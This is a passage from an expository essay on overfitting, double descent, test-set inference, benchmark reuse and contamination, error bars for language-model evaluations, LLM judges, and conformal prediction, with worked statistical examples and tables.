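- The total variation, relative to that of the strongest direction, is small compared with the number of examples, so that the weak directions don't swamp the signal.

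Apart from constant factors, the noise then adds

σ²(k/n + n/R)

to the expected squared error, where k is the number of strong directions and R is the effective number of weak ones. In the example, k = 1, n = 100 and R = 10,000, which gives the same 0.02σ².

These conditions are hard to meet if the distribution of the inputs is fixed and has infinitely many directions, because the variances must then shrink at almost exactly one rate, just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Many more patterns of variances qualify if the number of inputs is finite and grows faster than the number of examples. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to other measures of the size of the weights, such as the sum of their absolute values. It finds that exact fitting can be harmless for normally distributed inputs but harmful for others, or the reverse, so a result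 proved for normal inputs may not carry over to real data.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods by what happens to their error on noisy data as the number of training examples grows without limit.

| Kind of overfitting | Error with unlimited data | Example of an exact fit |
|---|---|---|
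| Benign | Falls to the lowest possible level | An average of all training labels, with weights that grow without limit close to a training point |
| Tempered | Stays above that level but better than guessing | The nearest-neighbour rule |
| Catastrophic | No better than guessing, or growing without limit | A polynomial with just enough terms to pass through every point |

The benign example follows the overall trend except for a narrow spike at each training point, where it jumps to the recorded label. New cases rarely land on a spike. The polynomial has to swing widely between the points to pass through them all.

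Neural networks turned out to be tempered. Mallinar and colleagues flipped a share of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and trained networks to tell animals from vehicles until they fitted those labels exactly. The flipped labels caused errors on correctly labelled test pictures, and adding training data did not remove them. In their classification experiments, the error with large samples rose roughly one for one with the share of flipped labels, so a network trained with 20% wrong labels misclassified about 20% of new cases. The nearest-neighbour rule does the same when the classes are otherwise distinct, because one neighbour in five carries a wrong label.

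These results are compatible with those of Bartlett and colleagues, whose result requires far more directions than examples. Mallinar and colleagues kept the problem fixed while the sample grew, as happens when someone collects more pictures of the same kind. They calculated that, for one common method of fitting smooth curves exactly, the extra squared error from noise still depends on the number of inputs, d, and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d. Their data sets were at most moderate in size, so the one-for-one pattern might not hold for the largest networks.

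### Does older statistics already explain this?

*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) has the subtitle "Textbooks Need an Update". In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) replies that the textbooks would need no rewriting if they had covered what researchers already knew. He reproduces the same behaviour with much simpler models. One, a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases for higher powers, fits simple data with a simple curve and can also fit pure noise exactly. Another older method, the Gaussian process, fits partly randomised CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and gets gradually worse on new pictures as the share of random labels rises, as the networks did.

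Double descent is also older than its name. Wilson traces it to a 1989 paper by the physicist Manfred Opper and colleagues. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites other early work, some of it from pattern recognition, including Marina Skurichina and Robert Duin's 1998 paper "Regularization by adding redundant features".

Wilson's theoretical argument relies on a bound that extends the earlier calculation for N candidate rules. Before seeing the data, the researcher gives each rule h a weight P(h), and the weights sum to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

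error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ]

If N rules have equal weights, ln(1/P(h)) is ln N, and a huge N makes the bound useless. But the researcher can give more weight to rules with short descriptions. For a rule that takes K bits to write down, ln(1/P(h)) is then about 0.69K, however many other rules the network could have represented. With 50,000 examples, a 1,000-bit rule that makes no training errors has a true error of at most 8.3%, with 95% confidence. Real networks take far more bits, but researchers can compress them a great deal after training. Using a refined version of this approach, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues proved in 2022 that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

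The bound also separates real labels from random ones. A rule that fits random labels in ten classes must store about 3.3 bits per example, which puts the bound above 100%. This is a good answer to Zhang and colleagues, who had asked for a measure by which their networks are simple.

Wilson's theory explains why exact fitting works when labels are nearly clean, but it guarantees much less about exact fits to noisy labels. If there are two classes and 10% of the labels are flipped at random, a rule that fits every label must store which ones were flipped, and that takes at least 0.47 bits per example. The bound on its error rate then cannot go below about 40%, even with unlimited data, although the nearest-neighbour rule errs on only 18% of such cases.

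In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) describe a related obstacle. If the Bayes error is 20%, a rule with no training errors still has a true error of at least 20%, whatever the sample size, so classical theorems that guarantee a small gap between training and true error cannot apply to it. The theorems are still correct, but they assume either a limited class of rules or a procedure that gives up some fit for simplicity, and these networks meet neither assumption.

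Sterkenburg and colleagues also object to explaining the networks' success by a preference for simple rules, because the same rule can have a short description in one language and a long one in another. They accept that bounds based on compression apply to individual networks, but those bounds are tight only if the rules that fit the data happen to be compressible. That is an assumption about the world, and someone still has to explain why it holds for photographs. I think this objection is right, though a researcher can check afterwards whether a particular network was compressible.

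Classical methods can also do more than seemed possible after the random-label experiment. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) applies a classical type of argument to exact fits with a limited norm and obtains guarantees under conditions like those of Bartlett and colleagues. Mallinar and colleagues point out, however, that this result requires at least as many inputs as examples.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that for methods other than deep networks, the second descent comes from how researchers count parameters. In their experiment with decision trees, Belkin and colleagues first added parameters by giving a single tree more leaves, then, once that tree could grow no further, by adding more trees. Curth and colleagues varied the two separately. Adding leaves eventually stopped helping or increased the error, as textbooks predict,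 while adding trees only reduced it. The error had peaked where Belkin and colleagues switched from leaves to trees, and Curth and colleagues could move the peak or make it disappear by switching earlier.

They propose counting effective parameters instead. All these methods predict a new outcome as a weighted sum of the n training outcomes. The effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new cases. For an average of the k nearest neighbours, it is n/k. In the pure-noise example, it is about 11 with either 10 or 1,000 inputs, but about 1 with 10,000. The largest model is the simplest by this measure, and plotting error against the effective number turns the double descent back into an ordinary U-shaped curve.

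Curth and colleagues also give a reason why statisticians would not have noticed a second descent. Statisticians often asked how well a fitted curve would predict new measurements at the *same* inputs, as when an experimenter repeats a trial with the same doses. Every exact fit predicts the old measurement at those inputs, so its expected squared error is 2σ² no matter how many parameters it has, and the improvement can appear only at new inputs.

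It is open whether this account extends to deep networks, as Curth and colleagues acknowledge. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* that deep learning is fundamentally different from fitting a statistical model and is more like teaching a student a skill. He describes a common procedure in which a network first learns from unlabelled pictures, for example by filling in missing parts, and a simple linear classifier then learns the labels from the network's output. Only the classifier uses the labels, and if it has far fewer weights than there are examples, it usually cannot memorise the wrong labels.

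### Stopping before the noise

In an interview for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton called it "very weird" that a network able to learn random outputs should find the real structure when there is one. He suggested that this happens because a big network soon makes no errors on the training data and then stops learning. He had tried a network of roughly half a billion weights on MNIST's 60,000 training digits, and it worked.

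That explanation suits clean labels like MNIST's. If some labels are wrong, training has to stop before the network fits every training label. Mallinar and colleagues tested this on photographs of the digits 0 and 1 from house numbers. When they stopped training at the best moment, test error approached zero as the data grew, even with many flipped labels. Test error was roughly proportional to the share of flipped labels when they continued training to an exact fit.

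They also tracked a network as it trained on outcomes that were always 1 plus random noise. Its predictions for new cases soon became almost as good as possible. Once its training error fell below the variance of the noise, the network could reduce that error further only by memorising noise, and its error on new cases rose and stayed higher.

Friedman's advice therefore remains useful for limiting the loss of accuracy. Fitting noisy labels exactly is not always harmful, but for the networks tested so far it usually lowers accuracy, by an amount that depends on how much noise there is. If the one-for-one pattern holds, random labelling errors in 0.5% of a picture collection lower an exactly fitting network's accuracy by about half a percentage point, which few researchers would notice. If 70% of patients relapse, a network that behaved the same way would be wrong about 42% of the time, compared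 with 30% for the best rule.

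## Can a test set take the place of statistical inference?

Researchers tested networks on pictures kept out of training and found that the networks could memorise wrong labels and still predict fairly well. No theory explained the result at the time, but they could measure it without one. For the same reason, Breiman wanted statisticians to use test sets more. Standard errors and significance tests may seem unnecessary if a test set can measure accuracy without any assumption about how the data arose.

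### What a test set guarantees

Take a classifier that someone has already trained, and let p be its error rate in the whole population of new cases. Draw n test cases at random from that population, and write 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer. Each entry is 1 with probability p, so it averages p. It lies 1 − p above this average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance is therefore

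p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent entries divides the variance by n, so the measured error rate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The calculation does not depend on how the classifier works, how many inputs it uses or how the data are distributed. Student had to assume a normal population, but when each entry can only be 0 or 1, p determines its whole distribution. Researchers don't know p, so they use the measured rate instead, which works well for large test sets. They can also avoid this substitution by using Hoeffding's inequality. With 2,007 test cases, it guarantees that the measured rate will be within about 3 percentage points of p at least 95% of the time, whatever p is. If p is near 5%, the standard error gives a margin of only about 1 point.

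Using a test set is still statistical inference, since the researcher draws a conclusion about a population from a sample. The test set makes this inference easy, but only if the test cases are a random sample from the population that matters and played no part in training or choosing the classifier. Breiman wrote that theorists of algorithmic modelling assumed only that the data are independent draws from a single unknown distribution.

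When noise is low, the standard error is small but still needed. Suppose one digit classifier makes 20 mistakes on 10,000 test digits and another makes 30. Each error rate has a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points, but the two rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points. If the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, that difference is about 1.4 times its own standard error. Classifiers that are all nearly perfect differ very little from each other, so chance can easily decide which comes first.

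### A network against a forest

On the postal digits, Breiman reported an error rate of 5.1% for a neural network and 6.2% for a random forest. The test set had 2,007 digits. The standard errors are

√(0.051 × 0.949 / 2,007) ≈ 0.49 percentage points

for the network and 0.54 for the forest. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.49² + 0.54²), or 0.73 points. The gap of 1.1 points is then about 1.5 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 2.5 points. Two equally accurate classifiers would differ by that much about 13% of the time.

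But the results are not independent, because both classifiers read the same digits. Both may well misread a badly written 4, and shared mistakes don't affect the difference between them. Only the digits that exactly one of them misread can help show which is better. If the two were equally accurate, each of those digits would be as likely to count against one as the other, like a coin toss. With m such digits, the difference in the number of mistakes would then have a standard deviation of √m.

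The network made about 102 mistakes and the forest about 124, a difference of 22. How strong this evidence is depends on the number of mistakes they shared:

| Digits that both misread | Digits that only one misread | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 214 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 166 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 106 | 2.1 |
| 90 | 46 | 3.2 |

The first row shows what we would expect if the classifiers' mistakes were unrelated. If they shared more than about 50 mistakes, the network's lead would be significant at Fisher's 5% level. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published this test in 1947, but readers cannot apply it to two error rates in a table because they need to know which cases each classifier got wrong.

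Even a clear lead for the network would be hard to interpret, because some of it could come from the designers' effort. The network had been "handcrafted to the data", in Breiman's words, while the forest was a standard run.

### One classifier or a way of making them

The standard error above treats the classifier as fixed, which is appropriate for a post office that has bought a particular machine. But someone who proposes a new learning method wants to know how well it will do with other training sets, and a single trained classifier provides only one observation of the method's performance.

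In 1998 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich listed four sources of variation in such comparisons: the choice of test cases, the choice of training cases, randomness in the learning procedure (such as a network's starting weights), and wrong labels. The usual standard error mainly covers the first. Suppose, on the postal digits, using another training set would typically change each method's true error by 0.6 points. Including this variation for both methods reduces the network's lead from 1.5 standard errors to about 1.

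Researchers often tried to account for sampling variation by randomly splitting their data into training and test sets 30 times and applying Student's t test to the 30 differences between two methods' error rates. Dietterich tried this procedure on simulated methods that were equally good and found a significant difference far too often. The 30 splits reuse the same examples, so they are not 30 independent samples. A researcher with 100 patients could bring the calculated standard error close to zero by splitting the data 10,000 times, without adding any patients.

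He advised researchers never to use this test. For methods too slow to train more than once, he recommended McNemar's test, which at least rarely gives false alarms. For faster methods, he proposed randomly dividing the data in half five times, each time training on each half and testing on the other. The two training sets in each division share no examples.

Xavier Bouthillier and colleagues measured several of these sources in 2021 by retraining networks many times on five tasks involving images, text and molecules. The choice of examples for training and testing caused the most variation. Researchers most often vary the random starting weights, because this only requires a new "seed" for the random number generator, but these weights generally caused less variation. Averaging many seeds on one fixed split, as Gorman and Sejnowski did with ten runs on the same two halves of their sonar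 data, therefore gives a precise estimate for that split alone. Bouthillier and colleagues recommended varying as many sources as possible in every run.

Some recent papers clearly separate the sources of variation. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compares training on problems that share a method of reasoning with training on problems that share a subject. Training on a shared method was better by 8.2 to 16.2 percentage points in the five models tested. The confidence intervals account only for the finite set of test problems, so the paper also gives the result for each training seed. The shared method did better in all 15 combinations of model and seed, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain the difference.

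### Using one test set again and again

A test set stops being an independent check once researchers use it to choose between classifiers. Suppose 100 classifiers all have a true error rate of 5%, and their scores on 10,000 test cases vary independently. Each score has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. The best of the 100 will typically show an error of about 4.5% through sampling variation alone, and researchers who publish that classifier will report an improvement that doesn't exist.

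The damage can be much worse if people use the scores to design their next attempt. Suppose someone fills in 500 answer sheets at random for a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, reverses every sheet that scores below half, and combines them all by majority vote. The combined sheet will get about 71% of the test right, because each sheet now agrees with the correct answers slightly more often than chance. On new questions, the same procedure is right half the time. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in 2015.

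By then thousands of researchers had been using the same test sets for years. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked the effects of this reuse by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then ran existing classifiers on the new sets without retraining.

| Collection | New test pictures | Fall in accuracy | Gain on the new test for each point gained on the old |
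|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | About 2,000 | 3 to 15 points | About 1.7 points |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 11 to 14 points | About 1.1 points |

Sampling variation can't explain falls this large, since a score near 70% on 10,000 pictures has a standard error of less than half a percentage point. The classifiers stayed in nearly the same order on the new test, and the best ones' scores fell the least. Overuse of the old test sets doesn't fit this result well, because it should have raised the newest classifiers' old scores the most and so made their scores fall the most on the new test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder.

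In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced much of the ImageNet fall to sampling variation in how the new pictures were selected. To match the original collection, Recht's team had selected pictures by the share of workers who agreed with the label. With only a few workers per picture, that share is a noisy estimate, so some pictures reached the required share by luck and were harder to classify than it indicated. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that correcting for this left only 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

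So researchers could mostly rely on the old test sets to judge which classifier was better, but not to estimate how often it would misclassify new pictures collected in much the same way. The worst case didn't happen, perhaps because people were trying to build good classifiers rather than exploit the test.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, bring another difficulty because they learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, which may include the test questions and their answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models and found that 38.2% reused material from earlier tests or human exams, which makes it more likely that a model has already seen the questions. Some benchmark organisers now keep part of the test secret. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret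 images, publishes its questions but not its answers. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data withheld from their developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

### When new cases come from somewhere else

A fresh, secret test set can still mislead if later cases differ from those in the test set. Efron demonstrated this with measurements of 6,033 genes in each of 102 men, 52 with prostate cancer and 50 without. He trained a random forest on a randomly chosen half of the men and tested it on the other half. It misclassified one of the 51 test cases, or 2%.

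Efron then divided the men by patient number, training on the lower numbers and testing on the higher ones. The error rate rose to 24%, although the groups were the same size as before and had the same numbers of patients and healthy men. He suspected that the study's methods had changed slightly as it went on. A random split puts men from early and late in the study in both halves, so the forest is trained on both periods before the test.

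The first result had a standard error of about 2 points, which would not lead anyone to expect a rise to 24%. The second test is closer to the situation of a hospital that wants to diagnose next year's patients, and the random split would have badly overstated how well the forest would do there.

Breiman split the data differently in his two projects for the Environmental Protection Agency. To predict ozone, he trained on the first five years and tested on the last two, because the agency needed forecasts for future days. To detect chlorine, he divided the compounds at random. A random split is reasonable if future compounds resemble those already collected and chemists measure them in the same way. The test set cannot confirm this, so someone has to judge it from knowledge of the subject.

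### Error bars for language models

A benchmark for language models usually has a fixed list of questions, and it isn't obvious what population they come from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random sample from a much larger, unseen collection of similar questions. The formula for the standard error of a test score then applies. If a model solves 84% of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, the standard error is about 2.9 points, so another model that solves 87% may not be better.

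Questions often come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions wrong. To allow for this, Miller adds a term for each pair of questions about the same passage:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions within the same passage. When a model tends to get the questions about a passage right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For an Anthropic model on DROP, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34, so the 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. Highleyman's data had the same problem, because each writer supplied 36 characters.

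Language models may also answer the same question differently each time, a source of variation that an ordinary digit reader doesn't have. Miller separates the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The choice of questions then contributes 1/12 and the randomness of the answers 1/6, each divided by the number of questions. Asking every question four times and averaging the results halves the total variance. Even unlimited repetition can remove only two thirds of the original variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

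Developers can also remove the randomness in a model's answers by setting it to give its most likely answer every time. Miller advises against this unless that setting is the one under study. In a true-or-false version of his example, it raises the variance due to the choice of questions from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance for a single random answer, and repeating the questions no longer reduces it.

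Pairing helps here, as it does with postal digits. If two models have equal standard errors and their scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the models has the same standard error as a single model's score. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference would be 41% larger. Miller therefore recommends that reports give the difference between models and its standard error, which readers cannot work out from the two averages.

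### Short tests and automatic judges

Difficult questions are expensive to write, so many tests of advanced abilities are short. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention one with 15 competition mathematics problems and another with 75 machine learning competitions. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error on 15 problems is about 10 percentage points.

The formula becomes unreliable when tests are this short. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, its measured error is zero, and so is its calculated standard error. But a model with a true accuracy of 86% would get a perfect score about 5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies and counted how often the usual 95% interval contained the right value. Even with 100 questions, it did so only 92.5% of the time.

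They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or one that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Wilson's interval contains every accuracy p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from p rather than from the score. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The calculation takes no more data and hardly any more work.

*Watson & Holmes* (2026) compared models with people on 37 questions about detective cases, but only five people had taken the test. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 was at the 98th percentile of human performance. After allowing for the choice of people and questions and for variation between runs, the 95% lower confidence bound was the 86th percentile. The small number of people contributed about as much uncertainty as the small number of questions.

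Many answers, such as essays, can't be checked against a list of correct ones. Researchers often have another language model grade them, then analyse its grades as if people had given them. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that this produces false findings, because automatic judges have consistent biases, for example towards longer answers. Grading more answers reduces the standard error but not the bias. High agreement with human graders doesn't prevent false findings either. For many measures of agreement, the risk was greatest when agreement was almost perfect.

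His remedy uses human grades for a small sample to correct the judge. Suppose the judge passes 80% of a model's 1,000 answers. The judge and people then both grade another 100 answers, and the judge passes 80 while people pass 74. The correction subtracts this six-point difference, giving a pass rate of 74%. If the judge was too generous on eight of the 100 answers and too strict on two, the correction has a standard error of 3.1 points, and the corrected rate has a standard error of 3.4 points. This is much larger than the 1.3 points calculated from the judge's grades alone, but smaller than the 4.4 points from using only the 100 human grades.

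### Almost every answer right

By late 2026 the best models were close to perfect on many simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. Each model answered every question six times.

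The first column of results below gives the share of correct answers. The second gives the estimated chance that the model gets a whole family right, which means answering each of the family's four versions correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. The margins are for 95% intervals.

| Model | Correct answers | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% ± 1.5 | 92.4% ± 4.3 |
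| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% ± 1.5 | 86.9% ± 5.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% ± 1.5 | 85.8% ± 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% ± 1.6 | 83.4% ± 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% ± 1.7 | 80.5% ± 6.4 |

For a score of 97% on 544 independent questions, the formula gives a standard error of 0.7 points. The published margins, which allow for the families, imply about 0.8. Treating all 3,264 answers from GPT-6.2 Astra as independent would give less than 0.3, which is too small because six answers to one question provide less information than answers to six different questions.

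The differences in the first column are small compared with these errors. If we treat the scores as independent, the first and last models in the table are 1.9 standard errors apart. On the stricter measure they are about 3 standard errors apart, even with much wider margins of error, because requiring consistency spreads out the models' scores. A paired analysis might separate them further.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did so 92% of the time because its mistakes kept falling on the same few questions. Other models were less predictable. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

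This matters for Friedman's explanation because the exam has very little label noise. Reviewers removed ambiguous questions. Of 544 human answers to one version from each family, 50 were wrong, and the reviewer attributed all 50 to mistakes by the person. The Bayes error must be close to zero, yet a model's result still depends on the wording of the question and on the particular attempt.

The questions are also far from a random sample of what people ask. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it, so the scores probably understate how often the models answer simple questions correctly in everyday use. The margins describe what would happen with more questions chosen in the same way.

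### Which questions does a score stand for?

In February 2026 NIST published a report on this problem, AI 800-3. NIST's summary of the report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 180 of 200 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, with no standard error, but as an estimate of its accuracy on similar questions, 90% has a standard error of 2.1 points. So even when two models clearly differ on a benchmark, it can remain uncertain which would do better on similar questions.

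NIST also recommends considering a statistical model of the answers themselves. In its simplest form, such a model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

where p is the chance of a correct answer and the difficulties vary from question to question according to an assumed distribution, usually a normal one. By analysing 22 AI models together on three benchmarks, evaluators could estimate both quantities. The intervals for accuracy on similar questions came out narrower than those from simple averages.

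The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, whereas a test set was originally attractive because it needed no data model. Breiman's objection applies here too, since the intervals may be wrong if the assumed model is wrong. NIST replies that the method provides some ways to check the assumptions. The method can also reveal differences that an average hides. On two tasks in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies, the AI models averaged about 83%. On the penguin task, their answers were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their accuracy varied more between questions, so a developer would look for different faults in the two cases.

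NIST also issued a draft guide to ordinary test practice, AI 800-2, and invited comments on it until the end of March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices in this area as "only beginning to emerge".

### How many reports give an interval?

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers published between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Such tools had been available since at least 1962, when Highleyman calculated confidence intervals for other people's error rates.

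Practice is better in some other parts of machine learning. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) covers research on networks of linked items, such as molecules or social contacts. The share of papers giving standard deviations for a good part of their results rose from 36.4% in 2017 to roughly 80% in 2022, and has stayed there. But a standard deviation calculated from several seeds on one test set leaves out the variation due to the choice of test cases.

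Friedman met his machine learning researchers at the conference now called NeurIPS, which asks authors in a checklist whether their main results have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. Under the checklist, which appears in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), authors should also state which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the split of the data or the starting weights, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error.

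None of these counts covers the reports that companies publish with new AI models. Public rankings usually leave out the uncertainty too, according to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration. *MÖVE* calculates 95% intervals and marks the models that it cannot reliably distinguish from the top-ranked one.

An interval from one laboratory would still leave out differences in how laboratories run the same test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. A difference of that size is many times the standard error on a benchmark with thousands of questions.

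## Do the two traditions still ask different questions?

Statisticians and machine learning researchers can run the same methods on the same data and want different things from the result. Efron describes 812 very ill newborn babies at a clinic in Africa, 207 of whom died. A logistic regression on 11 measurements, such as gestational age and body weight, predicted the outcome wrongly for about 18% of the babies, and a random forest for about 17%. Someone who only wants predictions could use either. But the regression also gives a coefficient and a standard error for each measurement, while a forest has no coefficients. Six of the 11 coefficients were significant. Researchers could compare the coefficients with those from a second year's 246 babies. The two sets had a correlation of 0.79, although one large coefficient fell from 1.10 to 0.41.

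| | Statistics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers want | The size of an effect, or some other fact about a population | A prediction for each new case |
| What counts as success | An estimate close to the truth, which later studies confirm | A low error rate on test cases |
| How they state uncertainty | Standard errors, confidence intervals, significance tests | Often only the test error, sometimes class probabilities |
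| What careers reward | A thesis and a few long journal articles | Many conference papers on several topics |

These are tendencies, and the first two rows follow a checklist by Efron, who was sure that readers could find exceptions to every item. The last row comes from *Rise of the Machines*, an essay from around 2013 by the statistician Larry Wasserman. He wrote that a single statistics paper can take years, while conference deadlines force machine learning researchers to finish, so statistics students graduate with "a single data point: their thesis work". He admitted that the deadlines also produce rushed work and half-developed ideas. His description is more than ten years old and may no longer fit either field.

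Wasserman also noticed that the two fields disagree about when a problem is solved. Statisticians consider the problem of recovering several normal distributions from a mixture solved, because maximum likelihood defines the answer and a standard algorithm searches for it, though the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find it. Machine learning theorists ask more about finite samples here, because they want a fast algorithm and a proof of how many observations it needs to get within a given distance of the truth.

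In another case, machine learning researchers had invented many ways to find a curved surface hidden in data with many measurements per observation. Statisticians, Wasserman and his colleagues, then asked how accurate any such method could be in the worst case. For a two-dimensional surface, they found that going from 100 to 10,000 observations can reduce the error by a factor of 100 if there is no noise, by a factor of 10 if noise pushes the points straight off the surface, and by only a factor of 2 if the noise is normally distributed.

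### Near-perfect predictions from interchangeable genes

Efron's prostate cancer data show why good predictions don't identify what matters. When he split the men at random into training and test sets, his random forest made only one error on the test set. The program also scores each gene's importance by adding up how much the gene improved the separation of patients from healthy men wherever a tree used it. Only 348 of the 6,033 genes scored above zero, and gene 1031 scored highest. Efron then repeatedly removed the highest-scoring genes and trained a new forest.

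| Genes removed | Errors among 51 test cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 |
| 80 | 2 |
| 160 | 2 |
| 348 | 0 |

The number of errors varied about as much when he kept all the genes and only changed the random split. After he removed all 348 genes, the new forest relied on 364 others. He removed those too, and the next forest made one error.

A high score therefore means that one particular forest used the gene a lot. It doesn't mean that accurate prediction requires the gene, and it is even weaker evidence that the gene contributes to cancer. The experiment also doesn't rule out that gene 1031 drives the disease. If it did, a forest could still predict just as accurately without it by using other genes that respond to it.

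A calculation shows how so many genes can be replaceable. Suppose 400 genes vary independently, and each differs between patients and healthy men by 0.2 standard deviations. With 51 men in each group, the standard error of each difference is also about 0.2. A researcher who tests 6,033 genes and corrects for the number of tests will probably not detect any of the 400. But if the researcher adds up each man's 400 measurements, in units of standard deviations, the two groups' totals differ by 80 on average, with a standard deviation of 20 within each group. A threshold halfway between the two averages misclassifies only 2.3% of men.

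This assumes that the researcher already knows which genes to add and in which direction they differ, whereas a forest has to learn both. Efron calculated that if there are 100 times as many irrelevant genes, accurate prediction requires about ten times as many informative ones, and identifying the informative genes requires about 100 times as many. He suspects, but has not shown, that rules built from many weak signals are also more likely to fail when conditions change. This would fit the forest's 24% error rate when he tested it on men with later patient numbers.

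Statisticians have adapted their own methods to data of this kind. Efron describes a study of narrowed blood vessels in the eye, with 15,358 people and about a million genetic variants. The researchers tested each variant separately and required a p-value below 0.05 divided by a million. So inference is still possible with large data sets, though these tests examined much simpler relationships than a forest could have used to make predictions.

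### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, adds a statistical guarantee to the output of any classifier. Instead of a single label, it gives a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version:

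1. Train a classifier, and keep n labelled examples out of the training as a calibration set.
2. Score each calibration example as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means a bad mistake.
3. Choose the permitted error α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, include every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

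With 19 calibration pictures and α = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th lowest score. If q = 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If the classifier gives a new picture probabilities of 0.55 for "fox squirrel", 0.35 for "grey squirrel" and 0.10 for "marmot", the set contains fox squirrel and grey squirrel.

If the new picture and the 19 calibration pictures are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution, the new picture's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It is therefore no higher than the 18th calibration score with probability 18/20, or 90%. This argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works. A bad classifier still gets 90% coverage, but its sets may contain too many labels to be useful.

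Noise also makes the sets larger. If 70% of patients of a certain type relapse, a set that covers 90% of those patients must usually contain both outcomes, however much data the doctors have. For clearly written digits, one label is nearly always enough.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, so the true coverage for any one set may be higher or lower. Its standard deviation across sets is about 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration examples and about 1.3 points with 500.

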